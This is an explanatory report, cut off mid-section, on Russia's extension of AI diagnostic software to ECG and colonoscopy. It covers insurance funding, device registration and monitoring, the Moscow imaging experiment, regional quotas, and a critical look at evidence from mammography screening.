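# Russia's extension of AI diagnostics to ECG and colonoscopy

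## The July 2026 announcement and how free health care in Russia is paid for

On 17 July 2026 Ilya Balanin, who chairs Russia's Federal Compulsory Medical Insurance Fund (FFOMS, or the Fund), said that Russian doctors would use artificial intelligence in electrocardiography and colonoscopy. The Fund finances most of the country's free medical care, so when its chairman talks about new software, public money is usually involved.

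In the version published by the state news agency RIA Novosti, *Russia Will Expand the Diagnosis of Diseases with AI* (2026), Balanin listed ECG and colonoscopy alongside the examinations that already used AI: mammography (breast X-rays), chest X-rays, fluorography (a simplified chest X-ray that Russian clinics use for mass screening, mainly for tuberculosis) and computed tomography (CT) of the chest. Those examinations produce still images, while an electrocardiogram records an electrical signal and a colonoscopy produces live video from inside the bowel. The extension therefore requires different software, and good results on chest images are weak evidence of how well that software works. Balanin said that AI was substantially raising the accuracy of diagnosis, and that extending it would speed up diagnosis and make errors less likely.

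Balanin made the remark in a long interview with the agency's Angelina Zaitseva, much of it about other matters such as kidney transplants, IVF and how often people should see a doctor. He spent three sentences on AI while answering a question about whether the list of free diagnostic tests was growing. He gave no product, developer, starting date, number of clinics or sum of money, and cited no trial or pilot project to support the promised gains. That is perhaps normal for a newspaper interview, but "faster" and "fewer errors" are factual claims that need support from other sources.

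Health minister Mikhail Murashko had described the same change months before the July announcement, in an article for KP.RU, the website of the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. RBC summarised the article in *The Health Minister Explained How and Whom AI Will Help in Examinations* by 2 February 2026. Murashko's list also included appointments with general physicians and preventive-medicine doctors, which Balanin's did not. Murashko added that the money was already in the year's cost norms, the average sums on which regions build their health budgets. RIA Novosti's *Balanin* (2026) reported that Balanin, too, said on 3 March that AI had been used on chest images in 2025 and that its use extended in 2026 to ECG, colonoscopy and other examinations. He gave figures that time, but they were for mammography.

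All three statements are based on a government decree of 29 December 2025, which names both examinations. The decree was more than six months old by the time of the July interview.

In February the minister wrote of systems that doctors would use. In March Balanin said the extension had happened, but in July he said the software would "now" come into use. It is unclear from these statements whether any clinic was using AI on ECGs in the summer of 2026. Part of the confusion comes from the way Russia pays for health care, in which one body includes a cost in a plan and another pays the clinic.

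### From the Fund to the clinic

Free care in Russia is paid for mainly through compulsory medical insurance (OMS, from the Russian initials). Employers pay contributions into the Fund for their staff, and regional budgets pay for people without jobs. The Programme of State Guarantees, a government decree, sets out which care is free, and insured people do not choose between benefit packages. Ministers renew the programme every year, with an outlook for the following two years.

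The current programme is the Russian government's *On the Programme of State Guarantees of Free Medical Care for Citizens for 2026* (2025). It lists the kinds of care and the conditions that the state covers, and sets the planned amount of each kind of care per person and its average cost per unit. It also sets the rules that regions must follow in pricing care. Every region then adopts its own programme within these rules. Popov (2026), in *The Health Ministry Has Prepared a Draft Programme of State Guarantees for 2027–2029*, reported the draft for 2027–2029 on 29 October, and public discussion of it closed on 13 November, according to Kommersant's *The Health Ministry Has Prepared a Draft Programme of State Guarantees for Medical Care to 2029* (2026).

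The decree puts average OMS spending for 2026 at 24,922.9 roubles per insured person. Of this, 1,998.6 roubles go to federal medical institutions, such as the large national research hospitals, and 22,924.3 roubles to all other clinics. Government budgets outside the insurance scheme provide a further 5,402.1 roubles per resident for care that OMS does not cover, such as treatment of tuberculosis and HIV. The whole Programme comes to about 4 trillion roubles, 9.7% more than in 2025.

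RIAMO's *Murashko*, a fuller retelling of the minister's article, explains that 24,922.9 roubles is a planning sum the state uses to work out the national budget. Nobody has a personal account with that amount in it, and a patient whose operation costs many times more still gets it free.

The money travels in steps:

1. The Fund sends each regional fund a subvention, which is a transfer with a fixed purpose. Its size depends on the number of insured people and on coefficients that allow for differences between regions.
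2. A commission in the region divides the planned volume of care among the clinics. At least once a quarter it compares the plan with what clinics have done and moves volumes around if necessary.
3. Insurance companies, which in this system act more as paymasters and inspectors than as bearers of risk, pass the money on to clinics.

The Fund contracts directly with federal institutions, so they can bypass the regional level. From January 2027, regional funds must also return most of the year's unspent subvention that clinics have not billed for.

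The Fund monitors care as well as paying for it. In October 2026 Balanin told the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, that the Fund, the regional funds and the insurers all check whether patients get diagnostic tests within the time limits. RIA Novosti's *The Head of the OMS Fund Spoke about Changes in the Programme of State Guarantees* (2026) adds that the Programme for 2026 shortened those limits for suspected heart disease, for the first time. Faster diagnosis was therefore already an official target, independent of AI.

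### Cost norm and tariff

Two words in this system are easy to confuse, and the AI announcement depends on the difference between them.

A cost norm is the average sum the Programme allots to one unit of care, such as a check-up. Regions start from this national planning figure when they draw up their budgets, and they may adjust it for the age of their population, long distances or the local pattern of disease.

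A tariff is the price that a clinic receives. Each region sets its tariffs in a tariff agreement, which the regional health authority negotiates with the regional fund, the insurers and organisations of medical workers. The *Tariff Agreement for Compulsory Medical Insurance in Stavropol Territory* (2025), for instance, is dated 24 January 2025 and is based on the federal insurance law, a ministry order about what such agreements must contain, and the Programme.

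In a made-up example, the cost norm for a check-up is 3,000 roubles, and the officials who calculated it assumed that 30 of these would go on AI software. A region might set a tariff of 2,900 roubles for a simple check-up and 3,300 for a fuller one. For a simple check-up, the clinic gets 2,900 roubles. Whether 30 of them go to a software company depends on the terms of the tariff and on what the clinic or the region decides to buy. The minister's statement that the money for AI was in the norms was therefore true and important, but it did not mean that clinics had the software.

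The ministry seems uneasy about how far regions can depart from the national figures. According to Popov, its draft for 2027 to 2029 would require regions to justify any change in their volumes or unit costs and to get the agreement of both the ministry and the Fund.

Clinics aren't paid separately for every examination, either. For outpatient care, many receive a fixed sum for each person on their register, whether or not that person comes in. *Methods of Paying for Medical Care Provided to Insured Persons under Compulsory Medical Insurance* lists exceptions that clinics charge for outside the fixed sum, including CT and endoscopy, which includes colonoscopy. ECG is not among the separate diagnostic tests for which the 2026 decree has regions set their own volumes and costs. The fixed sum therefore probably covers an ordinary ECG at a local clinic, in which case the clinic earns nothing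 extra by reading it with better software.

### The health check-up

The minister tied AI in particular to preventive examinations and to *dispanserizatsiya*, a free periodic health check-up for adults. People aged 18 to 39 can have one every three years, and people aged 40 and over can have one every year. Balanin told Zaitseva that people have a right to the check-up but may decline it.

The Russian Health Ministry's order *On Approving the Procedure for Preventive Medical Examinations and Health Check-ups* (2021) sets the rules until 1 July 2027 and covers working people, people without work and full-time students. The check-up has two stages. Everyone who comes goes through the first, a set of questions, measurements and tests that varies with age and sex. Doctors call people back for the second only if the first gives them a reason. *The Second Stage of the Health Check-up*, a page on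 spboms.ru, gives its purpose as further examination and a more precise diagnosis. For instance, a patient with signs of an earlier stroke sees a neurologist, and some middle-aged and older patients with several risk factors have an ultrasound scan of the arteries that supply the brain.

The ECG belongs to the first stage of this sequence, and most people past their mid-thirties have one routinely. Colonoscopy belongs to the second stage, when a doctor suspects bowel cancer, for example because a laboratory has found hidden blood in a stool sample. A list on spboms.ru, *Screening Measures and Examinations for the Early Detection of Cancer*, includes colonoscopy among the tests for tumours of the large bowel and notes that clinics may give an anaesthetic and may send the patient to a day hospital for it. AI software for ECGs would therefore be used on enormous numbers of mostly healthy people,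 while colonoscopy software would be used on far fewer people, a much larger share of whom would have an abnormality.

The government probably picked these two tests because an ECG looks for diseases of the circulation and a colonoscopy looks for cancer, the main causes of death in Russia. Under the decree, detecting these diseases is one of the purposes of check-ups.

Balanin said that OMS paid for 108 million comprehensive preventive visits in 2025, 10.5% more than the year before. This figure counts visits rather than individual people. He also said that the volume of check-ups had grown 6.5 times since 2020, though starting from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic makes the growth look larger. According to niasam.ru's *Russians Were Told What Will Be New in the OMS Programme in 2026*, Balanin said about 102 million people would be able to have a preventive examination or a check-up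 in 2026, which is a planning figure rather than a forecast of attendance.

The decree also requires a patient's insurer to review a check-up if, within a year, a doctor finds a disease that the check-up could have caught. The findings go to Roszdravnadzor, the regulator that registers medical devices, including AI software, and monitors their safety. In principle, this existing process could be used to check whether AI reduces missed diagnoses.

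### ECG, colonoscopy and decision support

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity. A nurse attaches electrodes to the chest and limbs, and a machine draws the voltage between them as wavy lines, usually over about ten seconds. From the shape and timing of the waves, a doctor can recognise an irregular rhythm, a fault in how electrical signals travel through the heart, or signs of a heart attack. Such a short recording can miss a disturbance that comes and goes, and an ECG taken at rest often shows no sign of a narrowed artery.

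In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the rectum and along the large bowel, then watches the lining on a screen while slowly drawing the tube back. The doctor is looking for tumours and for adenomas, benign growths that can develop into cancer. Instruments passed through the tube can take a sample or remove an adenoma during the same procedure. The doctor has to watch closely and can still miss a small flat growth, which may be on screen for only a second or two or be hidden behind a fold.

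A decision-support system is software that analyses a patient's data and gives the doctor a finding or a warning. With an ECG, it might print "possible atrial fibrillation" beside the trace. During a colonoscopy, it might draw a box around a suspicious patch while the camera is still moving. Before the July announcement, Petr Glybochko, rector of Sechenov University, a medical university in Moscow, told RIA Novosti that the doctor always makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

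The two basic measures of such software are sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it leaves unflagged. If 20 of 1,000 people have a certain heart condition, software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will flag 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 healthy people. A doctor then receives 67 warnings, of which only 18, or about 27%, are right. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it falls as the disease gets rarer. If only 2 of the 1,000 people were ill, about one warning in 28 would be right.

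The software can miss an illness or raise a false alarm. Developers can usually make one of these errors less common by changing how suspicious a result must look before the software flags it, but this makes the other more common. Balanin did not say which error would become less likely. Nearly everyone who has a first-stage ECG is healthy, and with a specificity of 95%, doctors would have to look into about 50,000 false alarms for every million healthy people.

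## Registration rules and the Moscow imaging experiment, 2020 to 2024

Roszdravnadzor must register diagnostic AI software as a medical device before Russian doctors can use it on patients. Government Decree No. 1684 (2024), *On Approving the Rules for State Registration of Medical Devices*, covers special software, alongside instruments and equipment, if its manufacturer intends it for preventing, diagnosing, treating or monitoring disease.

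Russia registered its first AI medical device, Webiomed, in April 2020. It analyses patients' electronic records and estimates their risks. Its developer, K-Sky, published yearly counts of registrations in *The Russian Market for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), which add up to 52 devices by the end of 2025. K-Sky sells software to the regions, so its market forecasts deserve some caution, but the counts are easy to check against a public register. Deputy health minister Vadim Vankov gave a total of 60 in October 2026, according to Prime's *Russia Has Registered 60 Medical Devices with AI* (2026).

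Most of these products read images. K-Sky puts the share at 75%, while *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Technologies* (Fedorov, Repin, Klevtsova and colleagues, 2026), a review, puts it at about 53% of the same number of devices. The two sources presumably sorted the products differently. On either count, Russia's experience with medical AI up to 2026 came mainly from scans and X-rays. About 3% of the developers that K-Sky lists work on endoscopy.

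### How software becomes a medical device

The current rules took effect on 1 March 2025. Products that reached clinics between 2020 and 2024 were approved under an older decree, No. 1416 of 2012, which the government amended seven times, including three times in 2020. Those approvals stay valid under the new decree until something in the product's register entry changes, so some of the software in clinics today probably still relies on tests from the earlier period.

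Astapenko (2025), in *New Aspects in Medical Devices Regulation in Russian Federation*, a set of Health Ministry slides, lists four risk classes for software, from 1 (low risk) through 2a and 2b to 3 (high risk). For software without AI, the class depends on the clinical situation, the kind of information the program supplies and how much that information affects the doctor's decision. Astapenko applies this test only to such software, which implies a separate rule for AI, and probably a stricter one. After launch, makers of class 3 devices have to monitor how their products perform in clinics.

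Next, an accredited laboratory runs technical tests to check that the product is safe and matches its documentation. Medical devices may also need toxicology studies, though these have no obvious use for software.

The next step is clinical testing. The decree defines a clinical test as a planned, systematic study, and such a study does not have to involve human subjects. A clinic that tests AI must have written procedures for building and verifying the data set. A test can therefore consist of running the software on stored scans with known diagnoses and counting how often it is right.

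Testing on stored scans costs little and puts no patient at risk, but it can make a product look better than it is. Suppose that half of 1,000 stored scans show disease, and that the software has the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the earlier ECG example. It will flag 450 ill people and 25 healthy ones, so about 95% of its warnings will be correct, compared with 27% in the ECG example. To judge how many false alarms to expect, a clinic needs to know how common the disease was in the test set.

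After the tests, an expert body under Roszdravnadzor reviews the file. On the route for Russian-made devices it has 25 working days, and it can ask the maker once for more material. It must reject a product that lacks proof of quality, effectiveness or safety, or whose risk of harm exceeds its effectiveness. If the review is favourable, the maker applies for registration and Roszdravnadzor enters the device in the state register.

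Pharmvestnik's *Roszdravnadzor Has Updated the Administrative Regulations for Registering Medical Devices* (2026) gives a time limit of 10 working days for Russian-made devices under the procedure approved in August 2026, but under the decree this covers only the final check and decision. The tests and the expert review come first, and the time the maker spends answering questions doesn't count toward the review's time limit.

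For registration, the decree defines effectiveness as a device's ability to fulfil the purpose its manufacturer set. If the stated purpose is to mark suspected nodules on a chest scan, the tests have to show that the software marks them. They do not have to show that doctors who use it find more cancers or find them earlier, or that fewer patients die. Answering those questions requires trials that compare doctors working with and without the software. Fedorov and colleagues write that many medical algorithms have yet to go through full clinical validation, and they call for randomised and prospective studies.

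Testers have had national technical standards since 2021. According to K-Sky, there were 24 by the end of 2025, covering subjects including clinical evaluation, technical tests, data sets and the control of changes in systems that keep learning after release. Some of the rules for the testers themselves are still changing. Pharmvestnik's *The Government Has Moved the Deadlines for Updating Data on Authorised Representatives* (2026) reports that clinics planning to run device trials now have until September 2027, a year longer than before, to confirm that they meet the new requirements.

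The national system is meant to be temporary. Russia belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs and trade bloc of former Soviet states, which has its own registration rules. Decree 1684 was originally due to expire at the end of 2026, but the government has extended it to 2028, according to Konsu Group's *Pharmacists allowed to work without mandatory accreditation until the end of 2026* (2026). Under the rules described in the Russian Health Ministry's *Changes in Russian regulation of medical device circulation* (2026), makers can register new devices nationally until the end of 2027 and amend existing files for a year after that.

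### New versions and reports of problems

A developer may retrain its model several times a year, but medical device rules developed around equipment that changes slowly. CNews' *K-Sky Has Connected Webiomed to Roszdravnadzor's Automated Monitoring System* (2026) reports K-Sky's complaint that practically every new version has needed new technical and clinical tests and then registration, a process that sometimes takes more than a year. Meanwhile, clinics can be stuck with software that its developer has already improved. Repeat testing can, however, catch a new version that does better on average but worse on some kinds of patient or scanner.

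Decree 1684 lets developers register a new version of their software in about 10 working days, compared with as many as 36 for a change that needs expert review. To qualify, the software must automatically send Roszdravnadzor information about the data it processes, the results it gives and any adverse events. Its purpose and working principle must stay the same, and the developer must still identify the clinical test results that support it. Roszdravnadzor can cancel the registration if it finds that a developer changed the file for other reasons.

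The August 2026 procedure also gives 10 working days for "software with artificial intelligence". This seems to refer to the route for new versions, so it does not show that Russia now approves new diagnostic AI products in two weeks.

Between 2020 and 2024, developers did not send data to the regulator, Roszdravnadzor, automatically. They were still reporting problems by hand in September 2025, according to www1.ru's *Medical AI Developers Will Be Required to Automatically Transmit Failure Data* (2025). People familiar with the plan for automated monitoring told the newspaper *Vedomosti* that Roszdravnadzor had no platform for monitoring AI and would have to build one from scratch, according to GxP News's summary of the report, *Roszdravnadzor pushes for automated monitoring of AI medical systems in Russia* (2025).

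Boris Zingerman, who directs an association of medical AI developers and users, compared the plan with reporting drug side effects. Patients notice a drug's side effects, Zingerman said, whereas an AI system has to collect information about its own failures. Software can record a crash or an unreadable file, but a missed tumour is much harder to record. If neither the software nor the doctor saw it, the log will contain an ordinary negative result, and only a later diagnosis, perhaps at another hospital, will reveal the error. Unless Roszdravnadzor can link the software's output to patient outcomes, the new data will show how often clinics use a product more reliably than how often it is wrong.

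Experts told *Vedomosti* that error data would expose the weak points of a developer's product to competitors and could damage trust in it. That is a reason for Roszdravnadzor to handle the data carefully, but a hospital choosing between two products would want to see it.

The pilot was running by March 2026, and K-Sky was among the first companies to connect. The pilot covers the product's field of use, the number of examinations and the results. CNews got its account from K-Sky, which stands to gain from faster approvals, and the account includes no findings from the monitoring.

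A wider change came into force on 1 September 2026. Kommersant's *An Automated System Will Take Complaints about Implants* (2026) describes a Health Ministry order that lets patients report problems with medical devices directly to Roszdravnadzor. Makers of class 3 devices must submit data on their products for the first three years after registration, or risk a suspension of at least 30 working days. The article covers pacemakers, prostheses and cosmetic fillers and does not mention AI, but any AI product in class 3 should face the same duty. Like other manufacturers, its maker would need data from clinics, and the order sets up no mechanism for getting it.

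### The suspension of Botkin.AI

The company Intellogic obtained registration for Botkin.AI on 3 November 2020. ICT.Moscow's *Botkin.AI became the first AI software for medical images analysis registered* (2020) describes it as the first AI program for medical images on the Russian market. It displays and processes CT scans, X-rays and other images in DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans. Roszdravnadzor temporarily halted its use in 2023, according to *Cifrovye tekhnologii i pravo* (Digital Technologies and Law).

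The reason for the suspension is unclear. *Cifrovye tekhnologii i pravo* mentions it right after discussing neural networks that misread images or produce findings without a basis in their training data, which suggests a diagnostic fault. But a regulator can also suspend a device because a safety report is missing or because the version in clinics differs from the registered one, and under the old rules frequent updates could easily cause such a mismatch. The suspension is therefore good evidence that Roszdravnadzor was willing to act against an AI product, but poor evidence of how accurate Botkin.AI was.

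In 2023 Roszdravnadzor halted the use of the software. This is separate from suspending its registration, since a product can stay in the register while clinics are forbidden to run it. Decree 1416, then in force, had no procedure for suspending a registration. BRACE Law Firm's *Cancellation and Suspension of State Registration of Medical Devices* dates that power to Decree 1684, which also added grounds for cancelling a registration.

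In September 2025 GxP News named Botkin.AI among the 48 AI devices then registered, 43 of them Russian, and www1.ru called it one of the market leaders. Neither report mentions that the regulator had once suspended the product.

Roszdravnadzor would have more options with a similar product in 2026. It could halt use at once if an adverse event had caused or threatened to cause death or serious harm. The specialists who run the monitoring told Kommersant that the automated system is meant to speed up this decision. If inspectors confirmed a threat to life and health, Roszdravnadzor would have to cancel the registration within seven working days. If a monitoring report were missing, it would first suspend the registration for 30 working days to give the maker time to supply the report.

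### The Moscow experiment

While Roszdravnadzor was registering its first AI products, Moscow began trying them out on a large scale. The city launched its computer-vision experiment in 2020 to find out whether software could help radiologists with routine scans from its public clinics. The registration tests could not answer that, since a product can do well on a prepared set of images and still be slow, fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner, or distract doctors with unnecessary marks.

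The experiment led to the MosMed.AI platform, which Fedorov and colleagues call one of the country's largest infrastructure projects of its kind. It connects clinics in various regions and builds AI algorithms into the information systems they already use. A clinic sends a scan to an AI service, which returns its result to the doctor, who reads the scan and writes the report. A clinic does not have to install each developer's program separately, and a small developer can reach many hospitals through one connection.

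Moscow also paid for much of the early development. According to K-Sky's report, total investment in Russian AI products for health care was about 4.7 billion roubles between 2018 and 2024, including grants. The state supplied 69% of this, and the city of Moscow supplied 63% of the state's share, or roughly 2 billion roubles. Private investors put in about 1.3 billion. The city was therefore by far the largest single backer of an industry whose products it was also testing, and it had an interest in good results.

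In 2022 Moscow opened a digital library of anonymised data sets for training and evaluating neural networks, according to *The Use of AI in Medicine* by Edidin, Bunkov and Kochetkova. In January 2024 NovaMedica reported that the mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, had announced new standards on AI in medicine, including radiology, partly to develop methods for testing how well such systems work. The standards would run for three years and might then become permanent national ones.

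Fedorov and colleagues report the best-known result, that decision-support software in Moscow radiology cut the time doctors spend describing an examination by 15 to 20%. They also report that it made doctors' conclusions more consistent. The software would save a minute and a half to two minutes on a ten-minute report. Russia is short of doctors, and a department that describes hundreds of scans a day would notice the difference.

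Still, the review reports this result in one sentence, with no sample size or error rate, so it is hard to know how reliable it is. Faster reporting is a benefit only if doctors miss no more than before, and a radiologist who trusts the software too readily will also finish sooner. Better agreement between doctors is ambiguous too, since two radiologists who follow the same mistaken suggestion will agree. To find out whether AI makes reports more or less accurate, the city would need to compare reports written with and without it against later biopsies and diagnoses.

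During this period GxP News reported that AI had been used in 9 million diagnoses in Moscow. That is well beyond the scale of a small pilot, but the figure does not measure how many of those diagnoses were right or how many would have been different without AI. These results are also best read as history, because they come from software of 2024 or earlier and developers have had time to replace most of those versions.

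The experiment has kept growing, and a 70th service was reported in July 2026. Three months later, the whole country had 60 registered AI devices. One product can probably supply several services, each for a different kind of scan, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

Moscow was also the first to pay for AI reading of mammograms through OMS. This mattered for the rest of the country because an OMS tariff brings in money for as long as the region keeps the tariff in place, whereas a grant to build or try out a product runs out.

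### What the ministry required of the regions

Outside Moscow, the federal government began with a quota. GxP News reported that Pavel Pugachev, then deputy health minister, told regions to introduce at least one AI product in their public clinics in 2023 and at least three in 2024. K-Sky's figures allow a comparison between the quota and the number of products Roszdravnadzor was approving.

| Year | AI devices newly registered | Minimum number of AI products per region |
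|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | none |
| 2021 | 10 | none |
| 2022 | 7 | none |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 14 | 3 |
| 2025 | 13 | 4 |

When the quota started, regions could choose from at most 25 registered products. The Health Ministry's *Introduction of Medical Devices Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) records that regions bought 106 AI devices in 2023 under a federal project, 67 for medical images and 39 for electronic patient records. The total counts each purchase separately, so it includes the same few products many times.

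In October 2024 the ministry put more pressure on the regions with an administrative order it called "federal incident No. 11". Every region had to introduce at least three registered AI products and use them in practice. Image analysis had first priority and the analysis of patient records second. For image analysis, a region could either buy its own software or use the services on Moscow's platform. Regions also had to set up working groups, issue a local legal act, provide the infrastructure and train doctors. The Fund and Roszdravnadzor took part, more than a year before AI appeared in the cost norms.

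By the end of 2024, 84 regions had met the target of three. Together they had introduced 412 products from twelve developers, again counting each product once for every region that used it, and 83% of these analysed images. Public purchases of AI devices in 2023 and 2024 came to 1.04 billion roubles, or about 2.5 million for each product introduced. This average is rough, because prices must have varied widely and regions could also use the Moscow platform.

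A quota of this kind is simple to enforce, but it counts products, so a region can satisfy it with software that reads a few hundred scans a year in one hospital. The October 2024 order called for practical use but set no minimum number of patients and no target for diseases found. The number of regions that complied therefore measures how well the ministry could get software into the system, not whether patients benefited.

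Much of what is known about these years comes from people who helped run the programme. K-Sky took its figures for 2024 from a journal article whose first two authors are the health minister, Murashko, and the deputy minister, Vankov. Gusev, Artemova, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2024) wrote the corresponding article for 2023, *Introduction of Medical Devices with Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Russian Health Care*. They are affiliated with a Health Ministry research institute, the ministry itself and the Moscow health department's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine. Bondarovich, Tyufilin, Tarasenko and colleagues (2024), who studied the regions' use of AI in 2023, mostly work at the same ministry institute. These officials and researchers are well placed to count contracts and installations, but an evaluator with no part in the programme would be more convincing on whether it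 was worth the money.

The quota keeps rising, to 5 products per region in 2026 and 12 in 2030. Funding was a problem from the start. In January 2026 K-Sky named the lack of dedicated funding as one of the main obstacles, because a region that had bought software with a federal grant might have no money left to keep it running. K-Sky also observed that AI saves the health system little while doctors use it mainly as a second opinion, because the clinic then pays for both the software and the doctor's full reading. To solve the funding problem, it proposed paying for the use of AI through OMS. To make AI cheaper overall, it wanted software that works without a doctor, which goes much further than anything the ministry had asked of the regions.

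## AI reading of mammograms and chest images across Russia in 2025

Clinics in 30 Russian regions used AI to read mammograms under OMS in 2024, and in 2025 the Fund extended the practice to chest X-rays, fluorograms and chest CT. www1.ru's *AI to be Used in Mandatory Medical Insurance System for Analyzing X-rays* (2025) reports that Balanin announced the extension in May and expected every region to be using AI on mammograms by the end of the year. Most of the published results on these four examinations are for mammography.

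### From image to report

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast from different angles. A widely used Russian program, Third Opinion Mammograms, analyses them with two neural networks. One outlines calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. The other looks for masses, differences between the two breasts and distorted tissue. The developer trained the program on about 4,000 mammograms labelled by three expert radiologists, according to *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*, a Moscow study by Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues published in August 2026.

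The doctor gets back a copy of the images with the suspicious areas outlined, and a draft report. In a sample report from the developer, Third Opinion, the program measures a mass at 36 by 26 mm, gives its location in the breast and lists the warning signs it did not find. The report ends with a category on BI-RADS, an international scale on which 1 means nothing found, 2 a benign finding, 4 a suspicious one and 5 a probable cancer. The company says processing takes under a minute. A radiologist then writes the final report, and any diagnosis of cancer comes later, usually from a biopsy.

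Chest software works in much the same way but looks for more diseases. An X-ray or fluorogram is a flat picture in which ribs, heart and lungs overlap. The program used in Sverdlovsk region checks these images for broken ribs, tuberculosis, pneumonia, growths in the lungs and an enlarged heart, according to Kommersant. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, so software can locate a nodule in three dimensions and measure it. This helps because a nodule that grows between scans is more worrying than one that stays the same. Vedomosti's *Medical Organisations from 75 Regions Have Been Connected to the MosMed.AI Platform* (2026) reports that Moscow's algorithms can identify up to 14 conditions on a single image.

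### One radiologist instead of two

Russian rules require at least two doctors to read every screening mammogram, as Shevchenko, Rozhkova, Kachanova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Features of assessing the economic efficiency of introducing artificial intelligence into the oncology screening system*. Two independent readers will catch some of each other's mistakes, but Russia is short of radiologists, so the second reading may have to wait until one is free.

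In Moscow, the software does the first reading and a radiologist does the second, an arrangement OMS has paid for since 2023. Balanin described the same change in the rest of the country, saying that one doctor with AI is enough where there used to be two. Officials usually call the software a "second opinion", although in Moscow it reads first. Rossiyskaya Gazeta used the phrase in June 2026 for clinics in the Siberian city of Chita.

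*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on the Active Detection of Breast Cancer* (Vladzymyrskyy, Vasilev, Shakhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes the whole process 66.4% shorter. Much of the time saved is probably waiting time between the two readings. Patients get an answer much sooner, while doctors save about one reading out of two.

In Moscow, the radiologist can see the software's result while reading the images, so the second reading is no longer independent of the first. If the software marks nothing, a tired doctor may look less carefully.

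Some countries use AI to sort mammograms by risk. The software scores each examination, one radiologist reads those with low scores, and two read those with high scores. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists' Mammography Workload* (2024) shows a case from Denmark in which the software gave a 67-year-old woman's mammogram the top score of 10 because of calcium in her arteries. Two radiologists read it, agreed that the calcium was not a sign of cancer, and did not call her back.

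A more radical option is automatic clearance, in which no doctor sees the images the software classifies as normal. This would save the most work, but any tumour the software missed would go undetected until the next screening or the first symptoms. Researchers in Moscow studied this option in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence for Sorting the Results of Preventive Radiological Examinations* (2024). In the insured service, a radiologist still looks at every mammogram.

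Sorting by risk keeps two doctors for the most suspicious images and saves work on the others, while the Russian method assigns one radiologist to every image, including those that most need a second reader. This difference matters for the evidence below.

### What the 4.4% could mean

Russian clinics carried out more than 3.2 million mammograms with AI in 2025, 2.7 times as many as in 2024, according to figures from the Fund that RIA Novosti published in March 2026. The volume is credible because it implies about 1.2 million in 2024, which agrees with Balanin's earlier statement that the technology had helped to examine over a million people. Balanin added that the number of cancers found when using AI in mammography had risen by 4.4%. This increase is much harder to interpret because the Fund published neither the number of cancers nor what the increase was measured against.

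Balanin surely did not mean that clinics found 4.4% more cancers with AI in 2025 than with AI in 2024, though his statement could literally mean that. Clinics read 2.7 times as many mammograms in 2025, so the number of cancers found per thousand mammograms would have fallen by about 61%, which would be a disastrous result.

A more natural reading is that clinics found 4.4% more cancers per thousand women than they would have without AI. If doctors alone find 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a 4.4% increase would bring the rate to about 5.2, which means some 700 more cancers found among 3.2 million women. That gain would be worthwhile, and its size is plausible. Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues cite a Swedish study of 58,344 examinations in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by 4.0%.

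To know whether AI caused such an increase in Russia, though, one would need to know which women the Fund used for comparison. If it compared 2025 with an earlier year, anything else that changed between those years could also explain the increase. The number of Russian women newly registered with breast cancer rose by 8.4% in 2023 and by 2.7% in 2024, so an increase of 4.4% is well within the ordinary range. If the Fund compared regions that use AI with regions that do not, differences in equipment, doctors and patients' ages could also explain the result. Women who have not had a mammogram for many years are also more likely to have an undetected cancer, so a region that brings them in for screening will find more cancers however it reads the images.

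Detection rates also depend on who gets the AI reading. In the United States, 747,604 women had mammograms at practices that offered an AI reading for an extra fee. RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024) reports that those who paid were 21% more likely to have a cancer detected. A woman may well pay because her mother had breast cancer, so researchers have to separate the effect of family history from that of the software. Russian women do not choose in this way, but the clinics chosen to get AI first may have been better equipped.

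Such influences are hard to separate in the Moscow figures. Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues used the share of breast cancers that doctors find through preventive examinations rather than after a woman comes in with symptoms.

| Year | Moscow | Russia as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| 2017 | 45.1% | 43.5% |
| 2019 | 40.5% | 44.1% |
| 2021 | 18.5% | 39.3% |
| 2022 | 28.1% | 38.9% |
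| 2023 | 52.3% | 44.0% |
| 2024 | 48.9% | 43.9% |

Moscow's share rose by 24 percentage points in 2023, when the new reading method began, and Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues conclude that AI made the decisive contribution. The table gives reasons to doubt this. Much of the rise was a recovery from the collapse of screening during the pandemic, and Moscow had already reached 45.1% in 2017, before it used AI. The share also fell in 2024, while AI was still in use.

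The paper also assumes that no other significant factor was involved. But Anastasia Rakova, a deputy mayor, told CNews in June 2025 that new mammography machines had helped to more than double the number of examinations in four years. That increase alone could raise the share. The software may well have helped, but this study cannot separate its effect from those of other factors.

### The Swedish trial

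The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Random assignment deals with the problem in the Russian figures because differences in age, family history and equipment even out in groups this large.

Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that the trial used Transpara, a commercial program from ScreenPoint Medical. The program scored every examination from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

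ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found at screening. The additional cancers may have included tumours that grow too slowly ever to harm the woman, and finding these makes her a patient without benefiting her. The researchers therefore waited to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

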